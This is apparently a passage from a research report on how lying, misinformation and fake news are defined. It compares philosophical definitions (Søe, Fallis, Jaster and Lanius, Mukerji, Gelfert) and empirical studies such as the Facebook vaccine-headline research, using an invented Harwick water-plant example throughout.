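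That explanation doesn't work for the Mopan Maya. Danziger compared them with Americans in 2010 and found that the Mopan word *tus* carries more blame than "lie" does. The Mopan blamed speakers for saying something false, whatever the speakers had believed or wanted. Mopan people often talk about beliefs and wishes, but they didn't treat them as relevant to this kind of blame. Some commented that God makes a dishonest statement come true so that no *tus* takes place. By this standard, the honest reporter with the careless clerk did worse than the reporter who made up a failure that turned out to be real. Augustine's rule that we should judge liars by their own minds is therefore not universal, though it may seem obvious to English speakers.

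### Four kinds of speech act

Researchers can record belief and truth separately without first deciding which combinations count as lies. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) does this with a logical model that has one set of facts for what the speaker believes and another for what is actually the case. An assertion is honest or dishonest depending on whether its content agrees with the first set, and true or false depending on whether it agrees with the second.

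These two tests distinguish four kinds of speech act. Icard and colleagues illustrate them with a simplified version of "The Wall", in which the prisoner, Pablo, answers his interrogators twice. He believes that his comrade Ramon is at his family's house, but Ramon is in the cemetery. In the first row of the table, Pablo instead knows that Ramon is in the cemetery.

| Kind of speech act | Does Pablo believe it? | Is it true? | Example |
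|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Yes | Pablo knows that Ramon is in the cemetery and says so. |
| Erroneous truth | Yes | No | Pablo says that Ramon is at his family's house. |
| Objective lie | No | No | Pablo says that Ramon is in Madrid. |
| Erroneous lie | No | Yes | Pablo says that Ramon is in the cemetery and happens to be right. |

"Erroneous truth" is an awkward name for a false statement, and calling the last row "erroneous lie" assumes the traditional view that a lie can be true. Someone who thinks lies must be false could rename that row "failed lie" and keep the rest of the table.

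Icard and colleagues then ask which of Pablo's answers different moral theories would permit. An absolute rule against dishonesty forbids both of his lies. A theory based only on actual consequences permits the answer "Madrid" but forbids "the cemetery", because the soldiers find Ramon there and he dies. Pablo's second lie did more harm than his first because it was true, so even people who judge lies only by their results have no general reason to excuse true ones.

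The model is too simple to use on news as it stands. It doesn't represent the intention to deceive, so a satirist's joke would count as dishonest if someone entered it as an assertion. It also counts any statement the speaker doesn't believe as one the speaker rejects. A reporter who has no opinion about whether a story is true would therefore count as a liar for printing it, and Icard and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't express bullshit. A scheme for news would need a third answer, "no opinion", to the question about belief.

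### What a fact-check can show about lying

If a lie can be true, checking the facts can miss it. A fact-checker who looks into the invented story about the water plant will find the inspector's file and rate the story true. The rating won't show that the reporter made it up. If someone finds out, she also has an excuse. Van Ditmarsch, whose logical definition of lying does not depend on whether the statement is true, concedes that a liar who turns out to be right can say with some justification, "Ah, so I was not really lying."

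If a lie must be false, the rating shows that she did not lie, but not that she did not try to. A rating of "false" would not prove that she lied, because nobody in this dispute thinks that falsity alone makes a statement a lie.

Lies that turn out to be true are probably rare, but a newspaper that keeps making up scandals about a badly run council will sometimes be right. Turri and Turri suggest that public debate would improve if people asked less often whether someone "lied" and more often whether they were dishonest. This is good advice for newsrooms, whether or not a lie must be false. An editor who learns that a reporter made up her story can dismiss her without waiting to find out whether it was true.

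## Why does falsity not settle whether a news item deceives?

Honest reporters sometimes publish false stories, and dishonest ones can deceive readers with true stories. Grieve and Woodfield sort news by whether the story is true and whether the journalist is honest, which gives four kinds of news. The table adds a real case of each.

| | Honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| True | Real news: in 2003 *The New York Times* reports that Jayson Blair made up articles. | Type III, true but meant to deceive: in 1870 Otto von Bismarck gives the press a shortened telegram. |
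| False | Type I, honest error: in 2006 newspapers report that twelve trapped miners are alive. | Type II, lie: in 1983 Soviet propagandists blame American experiments for AIDS. |

*The New York Times* investigated its reporter Jayson Blair and published the results. Blair's confession supports the report, and the paper had no reason to invent a scandal about itself.

An explosion trapped thirteen miners in the Sago coal mine in West Virginia. Messages from the rescuers became garbled on their way to the surface, and families and reporters heard that twelve of the men had survived. Many newspapers put this on their front pages, but twelve had died and one was alive. The newspapers believed what they printed, so the story was false but not deceptive.

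A Soviet operation called Project Infektion spread the rumour that the United States had engineered AIDS, beginning with a letter in an obscure Indian newspaper. The rumour was a lie from the start, but an editor elsewhere who repeated it in good faith would have made only an honest error.

In July 1870, Bismarck, the Prussian chief minister, deceived people mainly by cutting words from a telegram. The telegram described a meeting at Ems, where the French ambassador had pressed the King of Prussia for a promise about the Spanish throne and the king had declined to give it. Bismarck released a shortened version to the press, in which the king seemed to have snubbed the ambassador. Bismarck wrote in his memoirs that he had only struck out words, and that he expected the result to provoke the French. France declared war within a week.

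Grieve and Woodfield want researchers to separate honest errors from lies, because most studies of fake news label both "false". But their distinction is imprecise, since "honest" covers both what journalists believe and what they are trying to do. The Harwick reporter believes the clerk's false story about a late form, but she leaves out the form to frighten readers. Her story looks like an honest error because she believes everything she writes, yet she is also trying to deceive.

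### How honest reporters get things wrong

Sometimes a reporter's source is lying. In April 1983 the German magazine *Stern* announced that it had obtained Hitler's diaries. The forger Konrad Kujau had written them, and West Germany's federal archive exposed the fraud about two weeks later. Kujau meant to deceive people. The editors were careless but not deceitful, because they believed the diaries were genuine.

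The same applies to prewar reports that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which Grieve and Woodfield describe as fabricated to build support for the war. Even if officials did fabricate the claims, a reporter who believed them made an honest error, though one with terrible consequences.

Translators can also introduce a falsehood that nobody intended. In January 2006, CNN mistranslated a speech by Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, reporting that he claimed a right to nuclear weapons when he had said nuclear technology. CNN apologised, and the Iranian government barred the network from working in the country but lifted the ban a day later.

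Satire can mislead people who don't recognise it. In 2002 the *Beijing Evening News* reported that the US Congress was threatening to leave Washington unless it got a new Capitol with a retractable roof. The story came from *The Onion*, an American satirical newspaper whose writers had not expected anyone to believe it. The Chinese newspaper seems to have taken it seriously, so its readers got a false story even though nobody had set out to mislead them.

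Other outlets can use an honest error to accuse the publisher of something worse. *Different Spirals of Sameness* (2019), which examined 713,000 articles from 194 news sources, describes how conspiracy sites reacted to a mistake in the mainstream media and gave their readers a reason to distrust those media. Even if the mistake was real, it was poor evidence of dishonesty.

### One article, many claims

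Most articles contain many claims, some of which may be true and others false. Grieve and Woodfield object that a single verdict of "true" or "false" hides this. Some fact-checkers use a scale instead, but that still reduces the article to one number.

Suppose an article about the Harwick plant makes nine accurate statements about its history and budget, then adds an invented claim that the plant failed its inspection. If we count claims, the article is 90 per cent true. An honest article that makes ten claims and gets three dates wrong is only 70 per cent true. This method ranks the lie above the careless but honest report because it gives every claim equal weight.

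The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory of 2016 mixed true and false claims in this way. WikiLeaks had published real emails from the account of John Podesta, who ran Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and the Comet Ping Pong pizzeria in Washington was also real. Extremist websites claimed that the emails contained coded messages about a satanic paedophile ring that met there and elsewhere. A man travelled from North Carolina and fired a semi-automatic rifle at the pizzeria. An article could have quoted the emails accurately for several paragraphs, and its whole point would still have been the false claim about the code.

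Some unreliable sites invent very little. *Junk News & Information Sharing During the 2019 UK General Election* (2020) examined 22 of the most popular stories from what it called junk news sites. It found that nearly all of them spun reports by more established outlets, often distorting or exaggerating those reports, rather than making up facts.

### How true stories mislead

A writer can mislead people by leaving out a fact that would change their minds. Grieve and Woodfield mention criticism of American news organisations for leaving relevant information out of reports on mass shootings, depending on the race of the attacker. They treat this kind of selective and biased reporting as true but meant to deceive. That goes too far without evidence that the reporters intended to deceive, since they may omit things out of habit or prejudice. Bismarck's telegram is a clearer case of intended deception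 because he explained what he was doing.

Selection can mislead even when no single article leaves anything out. A newspaper could report every failed inspection at publicly owned water plants and none at private ones. Each story could be complete and accurate, so a fact-checker who took them one at a time would find nothing wrong, but regular readers would come to think that public plants are much more dangerous.

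Headlines can mislead because they have so little room for context. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes the researcher Jennifer Allen on the most popular Facebook story before the 2020 US election, about military ballots, mostly votes for Donald Trump, found in the trash. The story was real, but the headline left out that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump. An accurate article doesn't help people who never open it. NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* describes an analysis of more than 35 million public Facebook posts, in which users shared about 75 per cent of news links without clicking on them.

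In other cases a headline is true but suggests a false comparison. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2025) discusses a headline from *The Hill*, "Top health expert says vaccinated people are spreading delta variant". Some vaccinated people were spreading this coronavirus variant, but the headline mentions only them, so readers may conclude that they were spreading it as much as unvaccinated people, or more. The article itself was more careful, and noted that health experts were encouraging vaccination to curb transmission.

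Goel and colleagues also discuss a *Washington Post* headline, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". The headline was true, but readers could easily take it as evidence that the vaccine didn't work. Suppose that 900,000 people in a city of a million are vaccinated. If 20 in every 100,000 vaccinated people die of covid, that makes 180 deaths. If the death rate among the unvaccinated is five times as high, 100 of them die. Vaccinated people then make up 64 per cent of the deaths, even though the vaccine cuts a person's risk by four-fifths. The *Post* later changed the headline.

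There is no sign that the *Post* wanted to deceive anyone. Its story would therefore count as real news in Grieve and Woodfield's table, alongside reports that mislead nobody.

### Søe's argument for true misinformation

Søe's *Algorithmic detection of misinformation and disinformation* (2018) offers a way to classify such stories. She examined four projects for detecting misinformation automatically and found that each defined it differently. They also assumed that sorting true content from false would be enough.

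Søe's argument against this assumption starts with Grice's distinction between what people say and what they imply. Grice imagined a teacher writing a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher writes only that the student's English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. Anyone reading this will gather that he is no good at philosophy. Søe then supposes that the student is actually good at philosophy and that the teacher wants to mislead the reader. Everything in the reference is true, but it is intentionally misleading. Fallis had already called content like this "true disinformation".

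Suppose the head of the philosophy department believes the reference and repeats it to a colleague. The words are still true, and what they imply is still false, but the head of department doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Søe concludes from such cases that there is also true misinformation. Leaving out a vital detail likewise produces true disinformation if it is done on purpose and true misinformation if it is done through carelessness.

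False statements can be harmless. A satirist writes something false to make a true point, and most readers work out the point. A program that checked only for falsehood would flag the satire and approve the teacher's reference.

Søe infers that truth and falsity don't separate information from misinformation and disinformation. In her view, the main question is whether the content is misleading. If it is, the next question is whether someone is misleading people intentionally. Her definitions make misinformation unintentionally misleading and disinformation intentionally misleading, and both can be true. (Her "misinformation" is narrower than the sense used elsewhere in this report, which includes intentional cases.)

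She follows Fallis in calling content intentionally misleading if its source can foresee that it will mislead, even if that isn't the aim. By that definition, an editor who keeps a misleading headline because it attracts clicks would be spreading disinformation. But the headline would be deceptive in the sense used here only if the editor wanted readers to believe something false.

Søe considers the objection that falsity still explains the deception, because what the teacher implies is false. She replies that an omission may involve nothing false except the belief readers form. If their beliefs counted as part of the content, any text could become false if somebody misunderstood it. This reply works for omissions, but the objection has some force for implications, since a fact-checker could work out what the reference implies and check that too. Søe's argument rules out relying on the literal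 truth of the sentences, but it does not rule out this more demanding kind of fact-check.

### Is "misleading" too broad a category?

Almost any text can mislead someone, so critics worry that the category of misinformation has no limits. Uscinski (2024) complains that "misinformation" has lost meaning because researchers apply it to information that may or may not be false. One definition of misinformation is false or misleading information that people share in good faith. A writer for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, calls this definition "hopelessly subjective".

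Søe accepts that whether something misleads a person depends on what that person already knows. Following Fallis, she requires only that the content have a propensity to mislead, meaning that it is more likely than not to create false beliefs. Researchers could test this by showing a headline to one group but not another, then asking both groups the same factual questions. They would still have to choose the questions, but the result wouldn't depend only on their opinion of the headline.

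The threshold is harder to defend. A headline that gave a false belief to 15 million of its 50 million readers would not count as misleading, but one that misled six of its ten readers would. The result also depends on the audience, since epidemiologists would probably understand the *Post*'s headline correctly. It would be better to report how many readers a headline misleads, and about what, than to classify it as misleading or not.

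Sadloň (2022), in *Semantic Information, Misinformation, and Disinformation*, avoids the difficulty. He distinguishes the three by whether a message corresponds to the facts and by the intention behind it. This is tidier, but it stays neutral about whether a message misleads, and the *Post*'s headline was a problem because it misled.

Deciding what is false can also be hard. CSMaP's *We Failed The Misinformation Fight. Now What?*, an essay from a research centre at New York University, describes how hard it is to sort the world's information into true and false, including in elections and wars. Researchers who stopped using "misleading" would still face disputed cases.

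### Vaccine stories on Facebook

In a 2024 study in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tried to measure how much harm unflagged stories do compared with outright falsehoods. They studied Facebook in the United States from January to March 2021, the first months of the COVID-19 vaccine rollout. They compared stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with "vaccine-skeptical" stories, which had not been flagged but suggested that the vaccine could be harmful.

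Walsh's *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news* reports that the researchers first ran randomised experiments, in which they showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories and measured how each headline affected their intention to get vaccinated. Another group rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. Headlines suggesting that vaccines could harm people's health lowered vaccination intentions most reliably, whether or not there was good evidence for the suggestion.

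The researchers then used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links on Facebook, weighting each prediction by the link's number of views. *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts*, a report by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the main figures. False claims about the vaccine lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points in the experiments, and flagged links were more persuasive than unflagged ones when people saw them. But flagged links received only 8.7 million views, about 0.3 per cent of the 2.7 billion views of all vaccine-related links.

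After the weighting, the researchers estimated that flagged stories had lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. The estimate for unflagged vaccine-skeptical stories was 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. One *Chicago Tribune* story had the headline "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", followed by a note that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was investigating. It reached more than 50 million people and received over six times as many views as all the flagged stories combined. Penn Engineering reports that Allen roughly estimates about 3 million more people might have got vaccinated if they had not seen the unflagged stories.

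These totals are predictions that multiply small effects by very large audiences, so they would be too high if the survey overstated the effect of a headline on someone scrolling through Facebook. Earlier experiments give some reason for caution. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* reports no significant effect in its first study of vaccine misinformation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes from several experiments that the average effect of misinformation on intentions is small. The comparison between flagged and unflagged stories is more reliable than the totals, because it depends mostly on the difference in how often the stories were viewed.

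The study also shows less about truth than its publicity suggests, because an unflagged story isn't necessarily true. In her doctoral thesis, *Essays on Understanding and Combating Misinformation at Scale*, Allen (2024) points out that professional fact-checkers can't keep up with the volume of misinformation. Some false stories must therefore have gone unflagged. Allen nevertheless describes the unflagged stories as "factually accurate", and the *Tribune*'s story does fit that description.

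A bigger gap is that the researchers measured readers' intentions to get vaccinated, not whether they believed anything false. A reader who learns of a death under investigation and decides to wait for the result may not believe anything false. Others probably concluded that the vaccine had killed the doctor, or that such deaths were common. The experiments show that the stories discouraged vaccination, but not how many of the discouraged readers were misled. They also provide no evidence that the *Tribune* meant to deceive anyone.

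The study shows how much the definition of misinformation matters. In Scientific American, members of the research team write that narrowly defined fake news is only a small part of what gives people false beliefs. They argue that misinformation looks common and influential if the term covers anything that leaves people misinformed.

### Accurate articles in misleading arguments

People can also use an accurate article to support a claim that its writer never made. Goel and colleagues looked for this on Twitter between May 2018 and November 2021, in a panel of more than 1.6 million American users whose accounts they had matched to voter records. They used ratings by the company NewsGuard to identify outlets that regularly publish false content. They then looked for mainstream articles that the same users tended to share alongside articles from those outlets, adjusting for each article's popularity,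 and classed the top 1 per cent on this measure as "co-shared". For comparison, they took articles outside the top 5 per cent from the same mainstream outlets.

A program reduced the texts to short statements of who did what to whom, such as "vaccine kill people". The researchers called a statement a potentially misleading narrative if it often recurred in articles from the unreliable outlets or appeared in a claim that fact-checkers had rated false. Co-shared mainstream articles contained 0.94 of these narratives on average, compared with 0.58 in the other mainstream articles. Conservative audiences explained only part of the difference. After the researchers adjusted for each audience's politics, the odds that an article contained such a narrative were still about 1.24 times as high for co-shared articles.

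This is a modest difference, and the method for finding narratives is crude. One narrative on the researchers' list is "russian hack dnc", about the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee. One of their example sentences correctly says that the Mueller report blamed Russian hackers, and another is about arguments against that conclusion. The program gave both sentences the same label, so a match shows that an article discusses a topic in similar terms, but not that it supports a false claim.

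The individual cases are more persuasive. Goel and colleagues examined nine co-shared articles from liberal mainstream outlets about vaccinated people spreading disease. Three, including the one from *The Hill*, had at least mildly misleading headlines. Someone who shared one of these articles wrote, "THAT IS LITERALLY THE HEADLINE". Users also brought back old reports of particular vaccine failures to support claims about current vaccines. The reports might have misled nobody when they first appeared.

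According to UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, Goel thinks people promoting misleading narratives use mainstream sources to make their claims more credible. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the sharing data what each person believed. Many probably thought vaccines were dangerous and shared the articles in good faith as evidence.

*Information hazards as activity and content* distinguishes misinformation as a kind of content from misinformation as something people do. This matters because a reporter can write an accurate, honest article that someone else later uses to deceive. Judging the article true or honest therefore doesn't settle whether every later use of it is honest.

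### When falsity is good evidence

Falsity still matters. Someone who wants to know whether readers need a correction should check the facts before considering the reporter's intentions. The flagged stories on Facebook were also more persuasive per view than the unflagged ones, so they might have done much more damage with a larger audience.

Falsity can also be evidence of deception, but it is much stronger evidence at some outlets than at others. In an invented example, half the stories on a hoax site are deceptive, compared with 1 per cent at a local newspaper. At both outlets, 80 per cent of deceptive stories are false, compared with 2 per cent of honest ones. The table shows what a fact-check of 10,000 stories from each would find.

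| | Hoax site | Local newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and false | 4,000 | 80 |
| Honest and false | 100 | 198 |
| Share of false stories that are deceptive | 98% | 29% |

On the hoax site, a false story is almost certainly deceptive. At the newspaper, finding that a story is false raises the chance that it is deceptive from 1 per cent to 29 per cent, which is a good reason to investigate but not to accuse anyone. Even among the hoax site's 5,900 true stories, 1,000, or about 17 per cent, would be deceptive.

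The kind of falsehood also matters, because some mistakes are easier to make honestly than others. A reporter can easily get an inspection result wrong by trusting a clerk, but it is much harder to be honestly mistaken about having visited the plant.

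## What should the word "fake" pick out in news?

Calling a story fake is a more serious charge than calling it false, but scholars disagree about what "fake" means. Three stories about the Harwick water plant show how their definitions differ.

- A content farm, which turns out cheap web pages to earn advertising money, invents a report that the plant has poisoned forty people. Its owner neither knows nor cares whether anyone is ill.
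- A local website reports the same poisonings because the man who runs it is convinced that they happened. He has no good evidence, and he is wrong.
- A newspaper reporter writes that the plant failed its inspection, which is true. She leaves out that the only fault was a late form, because she wants readers to fear the water.

### Intentional falsehood

Allcott and Gentzkow (2017), in *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, define fake news as articles that are "intentionally and verifiably false, and could mislead readers". The content farm's story fits this definition. Allcott and Gentzkow exclude conspiracy theories, which they consider hard to verify and which usually start with people who believe them. They also exclude reports that are slanted or misleading but not outright false. By this definition, neither the sincere website nor the newspaper reporter has published fake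 news.

Intention matters less in their data than in their definition. They collected 156 election stories that fact-checking websites had rated false, but such a rating doesn't show whether the writer knew the story was false. They also count satire that readers could mistake for fact, such as the story that the Pope had endorsed Trump, which came from a site whose "About" page described its articles as satire or fantasy. Someone who writes satire or fantasy knows the story is false but may not want anyone to believe it.

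Their economic model describes fake news differently again, as signals "uncorrelated with the truth" from firms that invest nothing in accuracy. Such a firm aims at neither truth nor falsehood, which is closer to bullshit than to lying.

### Lack of truth and lack of truthfulness

Jaster and Lanius (2018), in *What Is Fake News?*, require two faults: the report lacks truth, and whoever puts it out lacks truthfulness.

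A report lacks truth if it is false, or if it is literally true but conveys something false. In January 2017 the website Breitbart reported that a mob in Dortmund had set Germany's oldest church alight on New Year's Eve. The church is not Germany's oldest, so that detail was wrong. But a firecracker had started a fire in netting on the scaffolding around the church, and the fire department described the blaze as small and easy to put out. Jaster and Lanius think that "set alight" is not straightforwardly false here, although it conveys that people deliberately burned the church itself.

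A publisher lacks truthfulness if it intends to deceive or if it is bullshitting. Harry Frankfurt, the American philosopher who made "bullshit" a technical term, distinguished it from lying. A liar has to keep track of what he thinks is true because he wants to lead people away from it. A bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose without caring whether it is true, so he may happen to say something true.

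The standard example comes from Veles, a town in what is now North Macedonia. Cimili and Satter's *In Macedonia's fake news hub, teen shows AP how it's done* reports that the Associated Press found about 200 websites there aimed at Americans. Some of the people behind such sites earned tens of thousands of dollars from invented stories about the 2016 election. Jaster and Lanius conclude from interviews with these people that they did not care whether the stories were true.

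The two faults can combine in four ways, and Jaster and Lanius give an example of each.

| | False | Literally true but misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to deceive | The Pizzagate story | Breitbart's report on the church fire |
| Bullshit | Donald Trump's claim to have the world's greatest memory | Trump's remark about "what's happening last night in Sweden", which suggested a terror attack that had not occurred |

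"Lack of truthfulness" covers some people who are neither lying nor "untruthful" as this report uses the word. The newspaper reporter believes every sentence she writes, but she lacks truthfulness because she means to deceive. The owner of the content farm has no view on whether anyone was poisoned, and he lacks truthfulness because he doesn't care. The phrase also leaves out some people who are untruthful. A satirist is untruthful because she says things she believes to be false, but Jaster and Lanius don't think she lacks truthfulness, because she is neither trying to deceive people nor bullshitting.

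Honest mistakes are never fake news on this account, however widely they spread. In 2002 the BBC reported as fact a hoax claiming that blond hair would die out within 200 years, and several other outlets repeated it. Jaster and Lanius count this as an error that went viral.

They also deny that fake news can be true. If a broadcaster invents a story that a politician has committed tax fraud, and the story turns out to be true, they call it a failed attempt to spread fake news, just as they think that a person whose intended lie turns out to be true has only tried to lie. They consider defining fake news by its lack of adequate evidence instead of its falsity, and concede that this might be better in theory. They say that the same reports would still count as fake news, but that can't be right, because the invented tax story has no evidence behind it and would now count. This seems an improvement,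 because an editor could call the story fake as soon as she learned that someone had made it up, without waiting to find out whether the politician had committed fraud.

### Bullshit presented as news

Mukerji (2018), in *What is Fake News?*, defines fake news as "bullshit asserted in the form of a news publication", which doesn't have to be false. Following Frankfurt, he requires that the publisher be indifferent to the truth and try to hide this indifference. The second condition excludes jokes. Cardiff University's *Bullshit You Can Believe In* gives the example of someone telling a joke about a horse walking into a bar. The teller doesn't care whether it ever happened, but doesn't pretend to care either.

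Mukerji counts a publisher as indifferent if he has doubts about a story but publishes it anyway, even if the doubts bothered him. This standard is so easy to meet that an editor who is 70 per cent sure of an early report of an explosion, but prints it as though she were certain, comes close to publishing fake news.

Mukerji also requires that the publisher assert the bullshit. In 2006 the BBC showed a woman in Shanghai having open-heart surgery with acupuncture in place of a general anaesthetic, but left out that she had also received powerful sedatives and local anaesthetics. Mukerji assumes that the programme's makers were trying to get the story right. If they hadn't cared what viewers concluded, he would call the programme "bullshit journalism" but not fake news, because it only implied that acupuncture could work as an anaesthetic. By this rule the newspaper reporter's story isn't fake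 either, which is a poor result because it excuses deceivers who choose their words carefully.

Sincere publishers raise a different problem. If the publishers of Pizzagate believed their own story, they were not indifferent to the truth in any ordinary sense, but Mukerji accepts that the story may still seem fake. He borrows the philosopher James Ladyman's idea that people can bullshit without realising it if they think they are seeking the truth but ignore the evidence. This lets him count the story as fake, but it means applying the word "indifferent" to people who care a great deal about the truth and reason badly.

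Mukerji admits one exception to his definition, the publisher who lies purely for the sake of lying, but he doubts that any such publishers exist. He thinks real publishers want money or political influence and will say anything, true or false, to get it. He therefore counts many people whom others would call liars as bullshitters. He treats Pizzagate as bullshit, while Jaster and Lanius list it as a lie, and neither paper has much evidence of what the story's publishers thought.

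### Design and counterfeiting

In *Fake News*, Gelfert (2018) defines the term as claims that someone deliberately presents as news and that are "misleading by design". Such claims are usually, but not necessarily, false. The design may lie in a single story whose author wants to mislead, or in how a whole operation works. For example, a site in Veles ran sensational stories because they attracted clicks, and its owner could foresee that readers would believe some of them, whether or not he wanted them to. Gelfert adds that such sites exploit known weaknesses in people's reasoning, such as the tendency to favour claims that fit their beliefs and to find repeated claims more persuasive.

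A newspaper that makes many mistakes doesn't meet this definition, because its procedures are still meant to find the truth. The newspaper could meet it if the people in charge knew that the procedures were badly flawed and did nothing. Gelfert is less clear about whether fake news must succeed in misleading an audience. He writes at one point that it must, and at another that it need only be likely to. The weaker condition is better, because otherwise an invented story would become fake only when somebody believed it.

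Fallis and Mathiesen compare fake news to counterfeit goods. A cheap copy of a Swiss Army knife is counterfeit because of how it was made and what the seller passes it off as. A story is genuine news if it has gone through the standard journalistic process, with trained reporters, fact-checkers and editors. It is counterfeit if it hasn't gone through that process but someone presents it as though it had, intending to deceive people and in a way that is likely to succeed. A counterfeit story can be true, but readers who believe it are right only by luck.

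On this view, fake news deceives readers mainly about where a story came from. That makes the definition fairly easy to apply to content farms, since an investigator can find out whether a site has a newsroom without knowing what its owner thinks about the water. It is harder to apply to a real newspaper. The reporter who left out the late form is a professional, and an editor approved her story, so the story is genuine if staff and checks are enough. But Fallis and Mathiesen also describe the people who produce genuine news as trying to be fair and accurate. The reporter wasn't trying to be, so whether her story counts as genuine depends on her intention.

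| Definition | What makes news fake | The content farm | The sincere website | The newspaper reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and Gentzkow | Intentional and verifiable falsehood | Yes | No | No |
| Jaster and Lanius | Lack of truth and lack of truthfulness | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mukerji | Bullshit asserted as news | Yes | Yes, if he ignores the evidence badly enough | No |
| Gelfert | Misleading by design | Yes | No, unless he knows that his methods are unsound | Yes |
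| Fallis and Mathiesen | Counterfeit journalism | Yes | Only if the site poses as a professional newsroom | Unclear |

The agreement about content farms is unsurprising, since most of these authors had Veles in mind. Jaster and Lanius's definition is the most useful for separating dishonest news from honest news. It classifies the reporter's work as fake news but not the work of the man who believes his own website, whereas a fact-check would do the opposite.

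### Disinformation as a function

Jaster and Lanius, like Gelfert, treat fake news as a kind of disinformation and refer to the analysis in Fallis's *What Is Disinformation?* (2015). Fallis reached that analysis by testing earlier definitions against awkward cases.

In 2005 the philosopher Luciano Floridi described disinformation as false information whose source knows it is false. But this description also covers jokes and road maps, since mapmakers knowingly draw roads wider than they are. The philosopher James Fetzer compared disinformation to lying, but a lie may turn out to be true and mislead nobody. A lie is also a statement, whereas disinformation can be a picture. During the 2004 US presidential campaign, for example, people circulated a composite photograph that seemed to show John Kerry sharing a stage with Jane Fonda at a rally against the Vietnam War.

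Floridi later defined disinformation as false information that someone conveys in order to mislead. This definition covers photographs but excludes disinformation that is literally true. For example, a television commercial showed Black Flag roach killer outperforming a rival brand. Nothing on the screen was literally false, but the roaches came from a strain bred to resist the rival's type of poison.

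Søe borrowed the definition from Fallis, and it also covers misleading effects that the source merely foresees. But the editors of *The Onion* can foresee that some readers will take their satire seriously, so Fallis removed foresight from the definition and kept only the intention that the information be misleading. The revised definition still covers a website that advertised a town in Minnesota as a tropical paradise. Its creators wanted to teach people to recognise false information online. They didn't want to mislead anyone, but the site would have been useless for teaching if it had been obviously fake.

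Even this version missed some cases. Many animals give alarm calls when no predator is near, then eat the food that others leave behind when they flee. Birds and squirrels probably don't intend to mislead, but they keep making false calls because doing so gets them food. Fallis sees a similar process in conspiracy theories. Many people who spread them are sincere, but some websites and media outlets attract a larger audience by promoting claims that people find convincing, which encourages them to promote more. But a benefit to the source can't be the whole explanation, because some deceivers harm themselves, such as patients who lie to their doctors about their diet and may get the wrong treatment as a result.

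Fallis's solution is to define disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading people. A chair's function is to be sat on because someone designed it for that, while a heart's function is to pump blood because it evolved to do so. Likewise, information can have the function of misleading because its source intends it to mislead, or because its source regularly benefits when it does. By this standard, all three Harwick stories can be disinformation. Even the sincere website's story qualifies if false stories about poisoning keep bringing the site readers who believe them.

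This reduces the need to find out what people believe. Where the function comes from a benefit, an investigator can look at advertising income and visitor numbers without asking what the owner believes. But income alone is not enough to identify fake news. *The Onion* also attracts readers with false stories, and Fallis excludes it because its readers come to be amused. The investigator therefore still has to find out whether a site's readers believe what they read, and a survey can help with that.

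Fallis's standard also has a drawback, because it could count editors as spreading disinformation if their headlines attract readers by misleading them, even if the editors never consider what readers will conclude. Most people would hear that as an accusation of deceit. Where the misleading function comes from design, the investigator still has to establish intention. Jaster and Lanius think this is unavoidable for fake news, because the publisher's attitude is what separates it from honest error. They point out that courts routinely judge intentions from circumstances, such as a killer's bankruptcy and prospect of inheriting the victim's fortune.

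### Whose state of mind counts?

The people who handle a story may have different purposes. The story of the Pope's endorsement first appeared on a site that called its articles fantasy. It became popular through another site, Ending the Fed, run by a young Romanian who said he had started it mainly to help Trump. Fallis and Mathiesen note that, for all he knew, the story might have been true. Readers then shared it, and some believed it.

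Mukerji looks to the intention of the publisher, who vouches for the quality of what appears. If a writer can post stories without anyone's approval, Mukerji would look to the writer's intention instead, and if several people decide together, to their collective intention. Fallis considers a press secretary who innocently passes on her boss's disinformation. It remains disinformation because the boss intends people to be misled. Gelfert similarly allows that fake news can pass through people who repeat it in good faith.

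Fallis and Mathiesen think that a story's status can change as different people publish it. A conspiracy theorist who posts a claim under his own name has produced neither genuine news nor fake news. If a teenager in Veles copies it onto a sham news site, it becomes fake, and if a *New York Times* journalist then investigates it, finds it true and publishes it, it becomes genuine. Pepp, with Eliot Michaelson and Rachel Sterken, instead defines fake news as the broad spread of stories that aren't the product of standard journalism but that the people spreading them treat as if they were. An article from *The Onion* could then become fake news by accident, if enough people took it seriously. This definition may be useful for studying how falsehoods circulate, but it can't identify deception, because there may be no deceiver.

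Even in the Veles business, the person typing a story could be indifferent to whether it deceived anyone while someone who helped him intended it to. Hughes and Waismel-Manor, in *The Macedonian Fake News Industry and the 2016 US Election*, interviewed residents and creators of disinformation there and traced the trade to one self-taught man, Mirko Ceselkoski. Fallis and Mathiesen mention a report that the teenagers may have had support from people who did intend to deceive the public.

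*From Veles with clicks* reports that in 2024 *Forbes* identified 67 Facebook pages that posed as American, 33 of them based in North Macedonia, and found that artificial intelligence had helped to create much of their content. If the owner of such a page publishes posts without reading them, nobody may ever have believed that a particular post was false. It would be hard to call that post a lie, or "intentionally false" in Allcott and Gentzkow's sense. But the owner chose to publish whatever the AI produced and to pass the page off as American, which meets Mukerji's conditions of indifference and concealment, and probably Gelfert's condition of misleading design. By contrast, an editor who uses the same AI to summarise inspection reports, checks the summaries and misses a mistake has made an honest error.

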